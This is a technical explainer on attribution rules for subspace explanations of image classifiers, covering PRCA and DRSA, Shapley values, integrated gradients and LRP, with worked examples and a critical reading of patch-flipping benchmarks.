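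However, clusters of activations may not cover the directions the model uses. Vielhaben and colleagues measure this with a completeness score, the share of the squared length of $w$ that lies within the span of the concepts. For the class "beach wagon", five concepts reached 0.89 in one version of the ResNet50 image classifier. In another version, trained with a different procedure, five concepts reached only 0.49, so about half of the squared length of $w$ lay outside their span. Averaged over the ten classes, 30 concepts in the second version covered less of $w$ than 3 concepts did in the first. A method that uses the response from the start would not assign subspaces to directions that have no effect on the score.

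The simple relevance calculation is also exact only when everything after the chosen layer is linear. For earlier layers, Vielhaben and colleagues suggest replacing the rest of the network with a local linear approximation, but choosing that approximation raises the same questions as choosing an attribution rule.

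## How the methods relate to Shapley values and integrated gradients

Shapley values and integrated gradients divide a model's output among features chosen in advance, such as pixels or neurons. PRCA and DRSA choose the features by searching activation space for directions worth scoring, and they use scores from an attribution rule to guide the search. Shapley values can supply these scores, so it makes sense to compare them with other attribution rules, but not with PRCA. Chormai and colleagues considered LRP, gradient × input, integrated gradients and Shapley values for use inside PRCA and DRSA. All but Shapley values fit their subspace formula exactly.

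### Two ways to split a score

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a reward among players who earned it together. Here the players are the $D$ neurons of a layer and the reward is the output $f(a)$. Start with every neuron at its reference value, switch the neurons to their actual values one at a time in a random order, and note how much the output changes when neuron $i$ has its turn. The Shapley value of neuron $i$ is the average of this change over all possible orders:

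$$R_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(D-1-|S|)!}{D!}\,\big[f(a_{S\cup\{i\}}) - f(a_S)\big].$$

The sum runs over all sets $S$ of neurons other than $i$. The vector $a_S$ has the neurons in $S$ at their actual values and the rest at their reference values. The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the neurons in $S$ come before $i$. The conservation property holds because the changes within any one order add up to $f(a) - f(\tilde a)$, so their averages over all orders do too.

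Sundararajan, Taly and Yan proposed integrated gradients in 2017. This rule moves all the neurons together, along the straight line from the reference point to the actual activations:

$$R_i = (a_i - \tilde a_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial a_i}\big(\tilde a + t(a-\tilde a)\big)\,dt.$$

In integrated gradients, each neuron's relevance is the change in its activation from $\tilde a$ to $a$, times the average slope of $f$ with respect to that activation along the straight line between the two points. These relevances also add up to $f(a) - f(\tilde a)$, because the small changes in $f$ along the line add up to the total change.

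The two rules can disagree even on a simple function. Suppose the later layers compute $f(a) = \min(a_1, a_2)$, so the output is positive only if both neurons are positive. A ReLU network can compute this function exactly, as $a_2 - \max(0, a_2 - a_1)$. Take $a = (2, 1)$, where the output is 1, and use zero as the reference point. This example and its arithmetic are not taken from the literature.

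Switching on either neuron alone leaves the output at 0, and switching on the second raises it to 1. Each neuron comes second in half of the orders, so the Shapley values give relevances of $(0.5, 0.5)$. Integrated gradients uses the slopes along the path from $(0, 0)$ to $(2, 1)$. Because $a_2$ is the smaller activation along the whole path, the slopes are always $(0, 1)$, and the relevances are $(0, 1)$.

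Both answers are defensible. Setting the first neuron to zero would reduce the output to zero, which supports its Shapley value of half the output. But a small change to the neuron would have no effect, which supports the zero relevance that integrated gradients gives it.

Gradient × input also gives $(0, 1)$. In ReLU networks without bias terms, it agrees with integrated gradients from a reference point of zero, because the gradient is constant along the line from zero to the input. LRP-0, the basic LRP rule, divides each neuron's relevance among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed to its activation. *When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019) cites several proofs that LRP-0 equals gradient × input in networks built from linear layers, ReLUs and max-pooling. So in a ReLU network without biases, three of the four rules give the same result, and only Shapley values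 can differ.

### One context vector for all directions

The subspace formula, $R = (U^\top a)^\top(U^\top c)$, requires a single context vector $c$ that works for every choice of $U$. For integrated gradients with zero as the reference point, this vector is the average gradient along the line:

$$c = \int_0^1 \nabla f(ta)\,dt.$$

The formula can be derived by describing the activations with coordinates along a new set of orthogonal directions. The straight line from zero to $a$ is the same line in the new coordinates. At every point on it, the slope along a direction $u$ is $u^\top \nabla f$, so the average slope is $u^\top c$. The distance travelled along $u$ is $u^\top a$, and multiplying it by the average slope gives the formula. We can therefore compute $c$ once for each input and then score any direction with two dot products, which PRCA's eigenvector calculation depends on.

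Shapley values behave differently because the points where they evaluate the model depend on the coordinates. In the example, switching on one neuron at a time gives the points $(2, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$. If the features are instead the diagonals $(1, 1)/\sqrt2$ and $(1, -1)/\sqrt2$, the points are the projections of $a$ onto them, $(1.5, 1.5)$ and $(0.5, -0.5)$, where the model outputs 1.5 and −0.5. Adding the first diagonal raises the output from 0 to 1.5 if it is added first and from −0.5 to 1 if it is added second. Its Shapley value is therefore 1.5, and the other diagonal's is −0.5.

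No single context vector reproduces all of these numbers. To match the per-neuron Shapley values of 0.5 and 0.5, $c$ must be $(0.5/2,\ 0.5/1) = (0.25, 0.5)$, but then the first diagonal's relevance is 1.125 instead of 1.5. Chormai and colleagues would still use this vector, because they compute Shapley values for the neurons and then redistribute them to the directions by LRP-0. The first neuron's activation of 2 consists of 1.5 from the first diagonal and 0.5 from the second, so its relevance of 0.5 splits into 0.375 and 0.125. The second neuron's activation of 1 consists of 1.5 and −0.5, so its relevance splits into 0.75 and −0.25.

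| Rule | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Diagonal (1, 1)/√2 | Diagonal (1, −1)/√2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact Shapley values | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Integrated gradients | 0 | 1 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Shapley values per neuron, then LRP-0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.125 | −0.125 |

Every rule conserves the output of 1 in both sets of coordinates. It may look surprising that exact Shapley values and integrated gradients agree on the diagonals after disagreeing on the neurons. The reason is that

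$$\min(a_1, a_2) = \tfrac12(a_1 + a_2) - \tfrac12|a_1 - a_2|.$$

The first term depends only on the first diagonal and the second term only on the second, so the two directions don't interact and the credit divides between them unambiguously. The approximation doesn't recover this division because it divides the credit between the neurons, which do interact, before assigning any to the directions.

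The choice of rule also changes which directions PRCA finds. If $(2, 1)$ were the only input, PRCA would find the direction $(0.53, 0.85)$ with a relevance of 1.62 under integrated gradients, and the diagonal $(0.71, 0.71)$ with a relevance of 1.125 under the Shapley approximation. If we keep only the direction found, the model outputs 1 in the first case and 1.5 in the second, so neither relevance equals the corresponding output.

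In image networks the approximation is coarser. Computing a Shapley value for every neuron at every location would take too long, so Chormai and colleagues suggest treating all the locations of one feature map (the same neuron across the image) as a single player. They then divide the map's relevance by the sum of its activations, which gives the same response at every location. Within one image, PRCA's matrix therefore depends only on the average activation vector, as it does for a linear read-out. A single image can then contribute only one direction with positive relevance, and any others must come from differences between images. The division could also become unstable in a network whose activations take both signs, since their sum can be close to zero even when the individual activations are not. Chormai and colleagues ran the Shapley version of their subspace tests only on VGG16 networks,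 whose activations are non-negative at the layer they used.

The overshoot described earlier, in which a subspace has more relevance than the whole layer, was much larger with this version. In one VGG16 network, PRCA's subspace had 2.6 times the layer's relevance with Shapley values, compared with 1.2 times with LRP.

### From directions back to pixels

A direction in activation space means little to a user without a heatmap showing where in the image it comes from. Producing the heatmap takes a second attribution step, which distributes each subspace's relevance over the pixels. LRP does this with a backward pass that keeps only the relevance flowing through the chosen subspace. Gradient × input does it with the chain rule. With both methods, the subspace heatmaps add up, pixel by pixel, to the ordinary heatmap.

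With integrated gradients or Shapley values, the exact second step would require us to recompute the subspace's relevance for each of many altered images, and each relevance is already an average over many evaluations of the model. Chormai and colleagues avoid this by freezing $c$ at its value for the actual image. The subspace's relevance is then a linear function of the activations, and we can attribute it to the pixels in the usual way.

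However, these two rules satisfy only a weaker form of conservation. If both halves of the network output zero when their input is zero, the scores of all pixels and subspaces together still add up to the output. But one pixel's scores across the subspaces generally don't add up to that pixel's ordinary relevance, so one can't present the separate heatmaps as an exact breakdown of the heatmap the user has already seen.

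### Cost and patch-flipping scores

The rules differ greatly in how much computation they need. Gradient × input and LRP each take one forward and one backward pass. LRP's modified rules add some overhead, but Chormai and colleagues found it to be less than a factor of ten. Integrated gradients needs a gradient at each step along the line, and Chormai and colleagues used 10 steps for pixels and 100 for activations.

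Exact Shapley values take too much computation for images. Grouping the pixels of a 224 × 224 image into patches of 16 × 16 pixels still leaves 196 features and about $10^{59}$ sets of them. Shapley value sampling instead averages over a few random orders of the features. With the 25 orders that Chormai and colleagues used, it requires roughly 4,900 evaluations of the network per image. Explaining several subspaces multiplies the computation for every rule by the number of subspaces.

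To decide which rules to use, they first compared them on ordinary pixel explanations, without any subspaces. The test was patch-flipping, which removes the most relevant patches first and measures how quickly the output falls. They ran it on two versions of VGG16, from the TorchVision and NetDissect software repositories, and on NFNet-F0, a more recent image classifier. The scores are areas under the curve, and lower is better:

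| Network | Shapley value sampling | LRP | Integrated gradients | Gradient × input | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16-TV | 4.91 | 5.78 | 6.18 | 7.08 | 8.32 |
| VGG16-ND | 4.64 | 4.91 | 6.23 | 6.24 | 7.85 |
| NFNet-F0 | 3.77 | 3.64 | 4.88 | 5.16 | 5.42 |

Each score is an average over 5,000 validation images, except for Shapley value sampling, for which Chormai and colleagues used only 500 because it takes so much computation. The largest error bar was ±0.13 for Shapley value sampling and ±0.06 for the other rules. Shapley value sampling clearly does best on VGG16-TV, but on NFNet-F0 the difference between it and LRP is too small to mean much. On NFNet-F0, gradient × input is hardly better than removing patches at random.

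The test conditions were not equal for all the rules. Shapley value sampling computes its scores by removing patches, and it used the same 16 × 16 patches as the test. However, it replaced them with uniform grey, while the test filled them in from their surroundings. Integrated gradients used only 10 steps, the low end of the 10 to 100 range that Chormai and colleagues describe as typical. For NFNet-F0, they chose LRP's main setting by trying five values on this same test. They didn't pick the best-scoring value, which would have lowered LRP's score to 3.54, because its heatmaps were noisier and harder to interpret.

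Chormai and colleagues used only LRP and Shapley value sampling in their subspace benchmarks. They derived the method for integrated gradients but didn't benchmark it, so the published evidence covers the rule that fits the formula only approximately but not one that fits it exactly.

The poor pixel scores are a weak reason for leaving it out. These tests used LRP-γ, which favours positive contributions by multiplying positive weights by $1 + \gamma$ before it computes each input's share. In VGG16, Chormai and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 0.5 in the first two blocks of layers, 0.25 in the third, 0.1 in the fourth and 0 in everything above. They extracted their subspaces at the end of the fourth block, so every layer above that point used LRP-0. LRP-0 equals gradient × input as long as the pooling layers pass relevance to their largest input, as they typically do. The context vectors in their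 VGG16 experiments with LRP were therefore essentially plain gradients, with zeros for inactive neurons.

Gradient × input ranked last of the four rules on pixels, but gradients were good enough for finding the directions. The gap between gradient × input and LRP on pixels can only come from the layers between the subspaces and the pixels, where the two rules differ. Integrated gradients might also provide better context vectors than its pixel scores suggest.

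### Dependence on the reference point

Like PRCA's directions, the scores depend on the reference point under either rule. In the minimum example, suppose the second neuron is normally at 1, so the natural reference point is $(0, 1)$ instead of $(0, 0)$. The model is the same, and its output at the reference point is still 0. But only the first neuron now differs from its reference value, so it receives all the relevance under both rules. For integrated gradients, this reverses the scores from $(0, 1)$ to $(1, 0)$.

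Chormai and colleagues used zero as the baseline, representing "no evidence", in both attribution steps. Setting the pixels to zero gives a uniform grey image after the usual standardisation, while setting the activations to zero means that no neuron in the layer fires. These baselines normally differ in a network with bias terms, because a grey image makes some neurons fire. Subtracting the grey image's activations would make them consistent, but it isn't clear that a grey image is the right baseline for a photograph.

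One can average over a distribution of reference points instead of choosing a single one. SHAP, a widely used family of Shapley-based scores, often uses the training data for this. The scores still depend on the distribution chosen. No reference point suits every question, so a report of relevance scores should always state the reference used.

### What attribution cannot tell us about changes

A more general objection is to the conclusions people draw from these scores. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) studies rules that are both complete and linear, which include Shapley values and integrated gradients. A rule is complete if it satisfies conservation. It is linear if, when the model is a sum of functions of single features, each feature gets the score it would get from its own function alone.

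A feature can have the same relevance in models that respond to it differently, even when it is their only feature. Take $f(a) = |a - 1|$ at $a = 2$, with zero as the reference point. The output is 1 at both points, so any complete rule gives the feature a relevance of 0, although increasing $a$ would increase the output. The relevance is also 0 for $-|a - 1|$, where increasing $a$ lowers the output, and for a constant function, where changing $a$ does nothing.

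Bilodeau and colleagues proved that a sufficiently flexible class of models contains a model with any given combination of behaviour near the input and relevance score. Their construction keeps the behaviour near the input fixed and changes the function further away, where it affects the comparison with the reference point. The theorem requires the reference point or distribution to extend beyond the neighbourhood of the input, and the class of models to include simple piecewise linear functions, as ReLU networks of reasonable size do.

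As a result, if someone uses the score to decide between two hypotheses about the model, such as whether the output rises or falls with a feature, they aren't guaranteed to do better than a coin toss, for which the rates of correct decisions under the two hypotheses add up to 1. The theorem is about the worst case, so the methods might do better on trained networks. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on eight standard datasets, with ten networks trained for each. They found SHAP and integrated gradients close to random guessing at telling whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the output, and at telling whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. Plain gradients sometimes did better on simple tabular data. On images no method beat chance by much, but each feature there was a single pixel, so the result doesn't apply directly to patches or directions.

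The theorem also applies to PRCA's directions when the context vector comes from integrated gradients, because the relevance of a direction is then integrated gradients in rotated coordinates. We therefore can't conclude from high relevance that strengthening a direction would raise the class score, or from zero relevance that we could safely delete it.

But relevance scores can still be correct for a narrower purpose, which is dividing the difference between this output and the output at the reference point among the features. PRCA and DRSA can use these scores to propose directions, which requires no claim about what would happen if those directions changed. For such claims, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend changing the input many times and running the model on each version. This is laborious for tens of thousands of pixels but feasible for four subspaces, so a method that narrows the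 search to a few candidates makes their recommendation easier to follow.

### LRP and the later layers

The theorem doesn't directly cover LRP in ordinary networks, because bias terms absorb some of the relevance and the scores no longer add up as completeness requires. Sixt and colleagues traced a different weakness of LRP to rules that propagate only positive contributions. The best known of these, the $z^+$ rule, ignores every input that lowered a neuron's activation and divides the relevance among the rest.

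Under this rule, every neuron passes its relevance down in non-negative shares that add up to 1. Suppose each layer has two neurons. In every layer, the first passes 60% of its relevance to the first neuron below and 40% to the second, and the second passes on 30% and 70%. If all the relevance starts on the first neuron, it arrives one layer down as $(0.6, 0.4)$. If it starts on the second, it arrives as $(0.3, 0.7)$. Five layers down, the two results are $(0.430, 0.570)$ and $(0.428, 0.572)$. They are nearly the same, so the explanation barely depends on which class we wanted to explain.

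Sixt and colleagues proved that long products of non-negative matrices converge in this way under mild conditions. They then tested the effect on 200 images with VGG16 and ResNet-50. For the rules that converge, the heatmaps for the correct class and a randomly chosen class were almost identical, with a similarity close to 1. For the other rules, the similarity was about 0.4 to 0.8. On an image with both a Persian cat and a spaniel, the $z^+$ rule gave nearly the same heatmap for the two classes.

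A rule needs negative shares to avoid the convergence. LRP-0 has them and passed the test. DeepLIFT, a related rule in which positive and negative relevance influence each other, also passed, but it failed once Sixt and colleagues removed that interaction. This is good evidence that they identified the right cause. But having some negative shares isn't always enough, because a common version of LRP that gives negative contributions half the weight of positive ones still converged.

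LRP-γ equals LRP-0 when $\gamma$ is zero and approaches the purely positive rule as $\gamma$ grows, a known result that *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions* (2025) restates. Chormai and colleagues used values of $\gamma$ between 0 and 0.5 in their VGG16 experiments. These values keep the negative weights, which may slow the convergence but doesn't necessarily prevent it. Sixt and colleagues didn't test LRP-γ.

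They tested a similar compromise, with LRP-0 in the final layers and a rule that favours positive contributions in the convolutional layers. When they randomized VGG16's weights, the heatmaps changed, but mostly by becoming stronger or weaker in whole regions of the image. The finer pattern within each region stayed the same.

This criticism affects the two attribution steps differently. In VGG16, it doesn't affect the directions, because they depend only on layers that used LRP-0. The heatmaps are more vulnerable, because $\gamma$ is positive in the layers below the subspaces. A DRSA heatmap that places one subspace on the ball and another on the court may well be right about the regions, but the fine detail within them may depend more on the image than on the subspace. In NFNet-F0, where $\gamma$ was 0.1 in every layer, the directions could be affected too.

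LRP's good patch-flipping scores don't answer the criticism. If LRP used LRP-0 in every layer of VGG16, it would score the same as gradient × input. Its advantage on that network therefore comes from the modified rules in the lower layers, the kind of change that Sixt and colleagues criticise. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) offers a theory of how such rules can find the regions whose removal matters and still be insensitive to random changes in the network's weights. Most ImageNet pictures contain one main object, as Sixt and colleagues point out, so a heatmap that highlights that object will do well at patch-flipping whichever class it was meant to explain. Images with two objects from different classes would be a better test.

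### What propagated relevance measures

Shapley values are defined independently of how they are computed, but LRP is defined by its procedure, so it is hard to say what its scores estimate. Xiong, Schnake and colleagues (2026) tried to supply the missing definition in *Normalized Relevance Measure as a Unifying Framework*.

The basic unit of these methods is a walk, a path through the network that visits one neuron in each layer. The propagation rule determines what share of each neuron's relevance goes to each neuron in the layer below. The relevance of a walk is the product of these shares along the path, multiplied by the output neuron's share of the total. If a hidden neuron receives half of the output's relevance and passes 60% of that half to a pixel, the walk through both has a relevance of 0.3. The relevances of all walks add up to 1, like probabilities, but some can be negative.

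The relevance of any neuron is then the sum over all walks that pass through it, and the joint relevance of two neurons in different layers is the sum over all walks that pass through both. LRP's backward pass computes these sums efficiently, using the same kind of algorithm that finds probabilities in a Markov chain. An ordinary LRP heatmap shows the joint relevance of each pixel and the chosen output. A heatmap filtered through one hidden neuron shows the joint relevance of each pixel, that neuron and the output. DRSA's heatmaps have the same structure with a subspace in place of the neuron, so the definition of joint relevance should extend to them. Xiong and colleagues, however, tested it on individual neurons, channels and clusters of activations.

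They compared joint relevance with the effect of removing neurons. For two sets of neurons in different layers, the measured effect was

$$f(\text{all}) - f(\text{without the first}) - f(\text{without the second}) + f(\text{without both}),$$

which isolates what the two contribute together. In a small network trained on handwritten digits, joint relevance had a correlation of 0.95 with this effect for pairs of hidden neurons, against 0.46 for the sum of their separate LRP scores. For pairs of channels in VGG16, the correlation was 0.53 against almost zero. For clusters of activations in VGG16, the advantage was small, at 0.40 against 0.33.

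These baselines are rather weak, because a sum of separate scores isn't meant to measure an interaction. A correlation of 0.53 also leaves more than 70% of the variation unexplained. Still, joint relevance takes little computation and carries information about the effect of removing the neurons.

Requiring relevance to add up to 1 can also keep it from growing too large as it passes back through many layers. Xiong and colleagues trained a recurrent network, which reads its input one step at a time, on sequences of 100 steps in which only one step determined the answer. Normalized relevance was highest at that step. Under the same propagation rule without normalization, relevance grew enormously at the early steps, where it had passed through the most layers.

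The framework clarifies what a propagation rule computes, but it doesn't show that the rule is the right one. The rule determines the shares, so changing $\gamma$ changes both the shares and the relevances, and all the resulting relevances satisfy the definition. Xiong and colleagues used the $z^+$ rule for the convolutional layers of VGG16, so the criticism by Sixt and colleagues applies to those results. Xiong and colleagues also sketch how to define walks for gradient-based and removal-based methods, which could eventually bring LRP, integrated gradients and Shapley values into the same framework, but they leave that for future work.

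## Tests that remove parts of the image

If a heatmap correctly shows which parts of an image support a class, removing those parts first should make the class score fall quickly. Patch-flipping measures how quickly it falls. Chormai and colleagues used this test to choose between attribution rules, and then to compare ways of choosing a subspace. For that comparison, they passed only each subspace's relevance back to the pixels and tested the resulting heatmap.

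### How patch-flipping works

The procedure divides the image into patches of 16 × 16 pixels and ranks them by relevance. It removes the most relevant patches, fills the holes from their surroundings, runs the network on the altered image and records the class score, counting negative scores as zero. It repeats this with the next patches in the ranking until none of the original image remains. To save time, later steps remove more patches than earlier ones.

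Plotting the score against the share of patches removed gives a curve, and the area under it is the AUPC:

$$\text{AUPC} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{\tau=1}^{T} w(\tau)\,\frac{f(x^{(\tau-1)}) + f(x^{(\tau)})}{2}\Big].$$

Here $x^{(\tau)}$ is the image after $\tau$ steps and $w(\tau)$ is the share of patches that step $\tau$ removes. The AUPC is therefore the average class score over the whole removal process, and a lower value is better.

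Suppose an image has four patches, which contribute 6, 2, 1 and 1 to a class score of 10. Removing them one at a time in that order lowers the score from 10 to 4, 2, 1 and 0, which gives an AUPC of 3. The reverse order lowers it from 10 to 9, 8, 6 and 0, which gives an AUPC of 7. The average AUPC over random orders is 5. Because the AUPC is in units of the class score, comparisons between methods are only meaningful on the same network.

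Chormai and colleagues ran the test on 50 ImageNet classes (every twentieth class in the list) with VGG16-TV, VGG16-ND and NFNet-F0. They also ran it on seven classes from Places365, a dataset of scenes, with ResNet18. The test images came from validation sets that were not used to train the networks or find the subspaces.

### One direction at a time

The first benchmark compares heatmaps made through a single direction. Chormai and colleagues knew of no published method with the same aim as PRCA, so the baselines are mostly simplified versions of it. Uncentred PCA does not use the model's response, the most relevant feature map is the best direction along a single neuron, and a random direction is not fitted.

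| AUPC, lower is better | VGG16-TV, LRP | VGG16-ND, LRP | NFNet-F0, LRP | VGG16-TV, Shapley | VGG16-ND, Shapley | ResNet18, LRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No projection | 5.97 | 4.98 | 3.75 | 5.30 | 4.98 | 3.60 |
| PRCA | 5.36 | 4.91 | 3.84 | 5.75 | 5.56 | 3.80 |
| PCA | 7.92 | 6.45 | 6.64 | 6.07 | 5.85 | 3.89 |
| Most relevant feature map | 7.67 | 6.81 | 4.55 | 7.30 | 6.93 | 3.98 |
| Random direction | 9.28 | 8.22 | 5.46 | 8.82 | 8.06 | 4.81 |
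| Largest error bar | ±0.30 | ±0.28 | ±0.10 | ±0.29 | ±0.27 | ±0.42 |

PRCA has the lowest score of the four methods in every column. With LRP on the ImageNet networks, its lead over PCA is far larger than the error bars. PRCA also kept its lead on VGG16-TV with LRP when Chormai and colleagues increased the number of dimensions.

With Shapley values, PRCA's lead over PCA is 0.32 on VGG16-TV and 0.29 on VGG16-ND, about the size of the largest error bars. On Places365 it is 0.09, with an error bar of ±0.42. These error bars may overstate the uncertainty about which method is better, because some classes have larger scores than others under every method. Comparing PRCA and PCA class by class would remove this variation, but Chormai and colleagues report only averages.

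PRCA and uncentred PCA may nearly tie on Places365 because of the layer tested. The ResNet18 activations came from the last block, after which the network only averages over locations and applies a linear layer. With a linear read-out, PRCA's direction lies halfway between the average activation vector and the class's weight vector. When no activation is negative, the top direction of uncentred PCA is usually close to the average activation vector, which limits how much the two methods can differ.

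PCA's worst result is on NFNet-F0, where it scores 6.64 and a random direction scores 5.46. The average relevance of PCA's direction is negative there (−2.22), so its heatmap probably marks much of the object as evidence against the class. Patch-flipping then removes the object late, which is worse than removing patches at random. This is the benchmark's clearest case of a high-variance direction giving a misleading explanation.

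On VGG16-TV with LRP, PRCA's heatmap scores better than the one made without projection, and Chormai and colleagues base their inference about inhibitory signals on this result. But the difference is only 0.07 on VGG16-ND with LRP, and PRCA is slightly worse than no projection in the other four columns, so the inference depends mainly on one network and one attribution rule.

The direction affects only the order in which the test removes patches. The full network processes every altered image, with no restriction on its activations, so the test can't show that one direction out of 512 contains nearly everything VGG16 needs. A direction that responds to anything on a basketball court could put the patches in a good order without distinguishing the ball from the players, and a network restricted to that direction might not recognise basketball at all.

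The benchmark also lacks an intermediate baseline that uses the PCA component with the highest relevance. Its current PCA baseline uses the component with the most variance. Adding the intermediate baseline would show how much of PRCA's advantage comes from searching all directions for relevance, and how much from not choosing by variance. The response matrix $\mathbb{E}[cc^\top]$ would be another natural comparison.

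### Total relevance

Chormai and colleagues also measured how much relevance reaches the pixels through each direction. They call this total relevance, and higher is better:

| Total relevance | VGG16-TV, LRP | NFNet-F0, LRP | VGG16-TV, Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|
| No projection | 11.47 | 6.57 | 17.22 |
| PRCA | 13.63 | 11.29 | 44.69 |
| PCA | 1.81 | −2.22 | 21.81 |
| Best single neuron | 0.97 | 0.30 | 1.11 |
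| Random direction | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

PRCA scores much higher than the other methods on total relevance, but this comparison is almost circular. PRCA selects the direction with the highest average relevance on training images, and total relevance is nearly the same quantity on validation images. The result confirms that the direction generalises to new images and that its relevance is preserved when propagated back to the pixels, but it isn't independent evidence that the network uses the direction.

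More total relevance doesn't reliably mean a better heatmap, either. With Shapley values, PCA's direction has more relevance than the whole layer, which is possible because of the cross terms described earlier, but its AUPC is worse than the unprojected heatmap's (6.07 against 5.30). With LRP on VGG16-TV, the best single neuron has about half the relevance of PCA's direction but a slightly better AUPC. Patch-flipping is more informative than total relevance because it compares the heatmap with the network's output.

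### Several subspaces at once

DRSA produces a separate heatmap for each subspace, so Chormai and colleagues had to test several heatmaps together. Each heatmap gives its own ranking of the patches. At every step, the modified procedure removes the next patches from each ranking. If two rankings contain the same patch, the procedure removes it only once.

The tests used four subspaces of equal size per layer, each with 128 dimensions in VGG16. DSA, the most informative baseline, uses the same objective as DRSA but replaces the model's response with the activations. It therefore chooses subspaces from the activations alone and uses the response only afterwards, to compute the relevance shown in its heatmaps.

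The other two baselines use labels from Broden, a dataset in which people have marked objects, parts, materials, textures and colours. NetDissect takes the top 0.5% of each neuron's responses and compares their locations with the labelled regions. It assigns the neuron to the concept with the greatest overlap, and neurons that share a concept form a subspace. Interpretable basis decomposition (IBD) trains a linear classifier for each concept and writes a class's weight vector as a combination of these classifiers' weights plus a remainder.

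| AUPC, lower is better | VGG16-TV, LRP | VGG16-ND, LRP | NFNet-F0, LRP | VGG16-TV, Shapley | VGG16-ND, Shapley | ResNet18, LRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undivided | 5.97 | 4.98 | 3.75 | 5.54 | 5.20 | 3.60 |
| DRSA | 2.81 | 2.53 | 1.96 | 2.52 | 2.45 | 2.16 |
| DSA | 3.20 | 2.80 | 1.96 | 2.76 | 2.64 | 2.40 |
| NetDissect | 3.36 | 3.03 | – | 3.30 | 3.03 | – |
| IBD | – | – | – | – | – | 2.57 |
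| Random subspaces | 4.07 | 3.47 | 3.39 | 2.96 | 2.78 | 3.23 |
| Largest error bar | ±0.20 | ±0.16 | ±0.08 | ±0.25 | ±0.20 | ±0.40 |

Even a random division of the heatmap into four parts lowers the AUPC on VGG16-TV from 5.97 to 4.07 with LRP and from 5.54 to 2.96 with Shapley values, probably because four rankings can remove up to four times as many patches per step as one. DRSA's score of 2.81 with LRP should therefore be compared with the scores of other four-part divisions, not with the undivided heatmap's 5.97.

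Compared with those, DRSA is best or tied for best in every column. Its lead over DSA is clearest on the two VGG16 networks with LRP, at 0.39 and 0.27. The two methods tie at 1.96 on NFNet-F0. In the remaining columns, DRSA leads by 0.19 to 0.24, which is no larger than the error bars. Chormai and colleagues averaged the Shapley results over only 10 images per class.

Most of the improvement over random subspaces doesn't require the model's response. On VGG16-TV with LRP, DSA achieves about 70% of DRSA's improvement, and on NFNet-F0 it achieves all of it. With Shapley values, the share is a little under half. The structure of the activations alone therefore identifies distinct pieces of evidence fairly well, provided they are then scored by relevance. These results support building relevance into the search less strongly than the PRCA results with LRP, where ignoring the response worsened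 performance much more.

The comparison with NetDissect is uneven because four of its concepts cover only about 18 of the layer's 512 dimensions, whereas DRSA's subspaces cover the whole layer. NetDissect normally leaves out neurons whose overlap with every concept is below 4%, but Chormai and colleagues dropped this condition so that every neuron would have a concept. In the layer of VGG16-TV they used, this raised the number of concepts from 51 to 114, which leaves between four and five neurons per concept on average. They also ranked NetDissect's concepts separately for each image, by relevance per neuron, which should help it, but with Shapley values it still did worse than random subspaces. NetDissect also names each concept, an advantage that patch-flipping doesn't measure.

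IBD's concept vectors aren't orthogonal, so Chormai and colleagues had to adapt the relevance formula to use IBD. They tested IBD only on Places365, where it scored 2.57 and DRSA scored 2.16. Given an error bar of ±0.40, these scores are too close to separate the two methods.

They also compared DRSA with DSA in other layers of the two VGG16 networks and with 2, 4, 8 and 16 subspaces, using LRP throughout. DRSA generally remained ahead, so its lead on these networks doesn't depend on one particular layer or number of subspaces. They didn't repeat these variations on NFNet-F0, where the methods tied.

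### A preference for separate regions

The modified test favours subspaces whose heatmaps cover different parts of the image. If two heatmaps rank the patches identically, using both to choose which patches to remove does no more damage than using one, whereas each step removes twice as much of the image if they highlight different regions.

Chormai and colleagues intended the test to verify that the components highlight distinct visual elements, and they argue that concepts in convolutional networks tend to be spatially separate. That assumption is reasonable for a ball and a court. But a zebra's stripes and outline occupy many of the same patches, so a method that cleanly separated texture from shape might gain little on this test.

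On VGG16-TV, DRSA lowered the AUPC most for the zebra class, followed by the drilling platform and the steam locomotive. Chormai and colleagues suggest that this is because the evidence for a zebra comes from its shape, texture and surroundings. But they describe the four components in example images as the body, the legs, the top of the body and other features. Those are mostly regions of the animal, and that kind of division scores well on this test.

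They also measured spatial separation directly, using a separability score. To compute it, they take the highest relevance that any component gives each pixel, add these values up over the image and subtract the total relevance of the strongest component. For example, suppose an ordinary heatmap assigns a relevance of 3 to each of two patches. Splitting it into $(3, 0)$ and $(0, 3)$ gives a separability of $6 - 3 = 3$, while splitting it into two copies of $(1.5, 1.5)$ gives $3 - 3 = 0$.

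On VGG16-TV with LRP, separability was 7.24 for DRSA, 5.03 for DSA and 2.16 for random subspaces. Peakness, a second measure that sums the highest pixel relevance in each component, gave the same order. On NFNet-F0, DRSA's separability was 1.94 and DSA's was 1.13, although their AUPCs were equal. Greater separation between the heatmaps therefore doesn't always mean that the network's score falls sooner.

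One reason may be that separability also rises when components cancel each other. The same heatmap of $(3, 3)$ is also the sum of $(5, -2)$ and $(-2, 5)$, and this split has a separability of $10 - 3 = 7$. That is more than twice the separability of the clean split, although it only adds positive and negative relevance that cancels out.

### What fills the holes

Removing a patch means putting something else in its place, and the network responds to the replacement too. Chormai and colleagues used Telea's algorithm, a standard image-repair method that fills a hole from nearby pixels. They removed patches instead of gradually inserting them into an empty image because filling a few holes is easier than reconstructing a picture from a few patches. This makes the images more realistic in the early steps, but by the late steps most of the image is generated by the algorithm.

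Filling a removed patch from its surroundings can also restore the evidence the test was meant to remove. If the patch came from the middle of a basketball court, the filled image probably shows more court, and the score may hardly change even if the network relies on the court. The ball covers fewer patches and is harder to restore. The test may therefore underrate evidence that is spread over large uniform areas.

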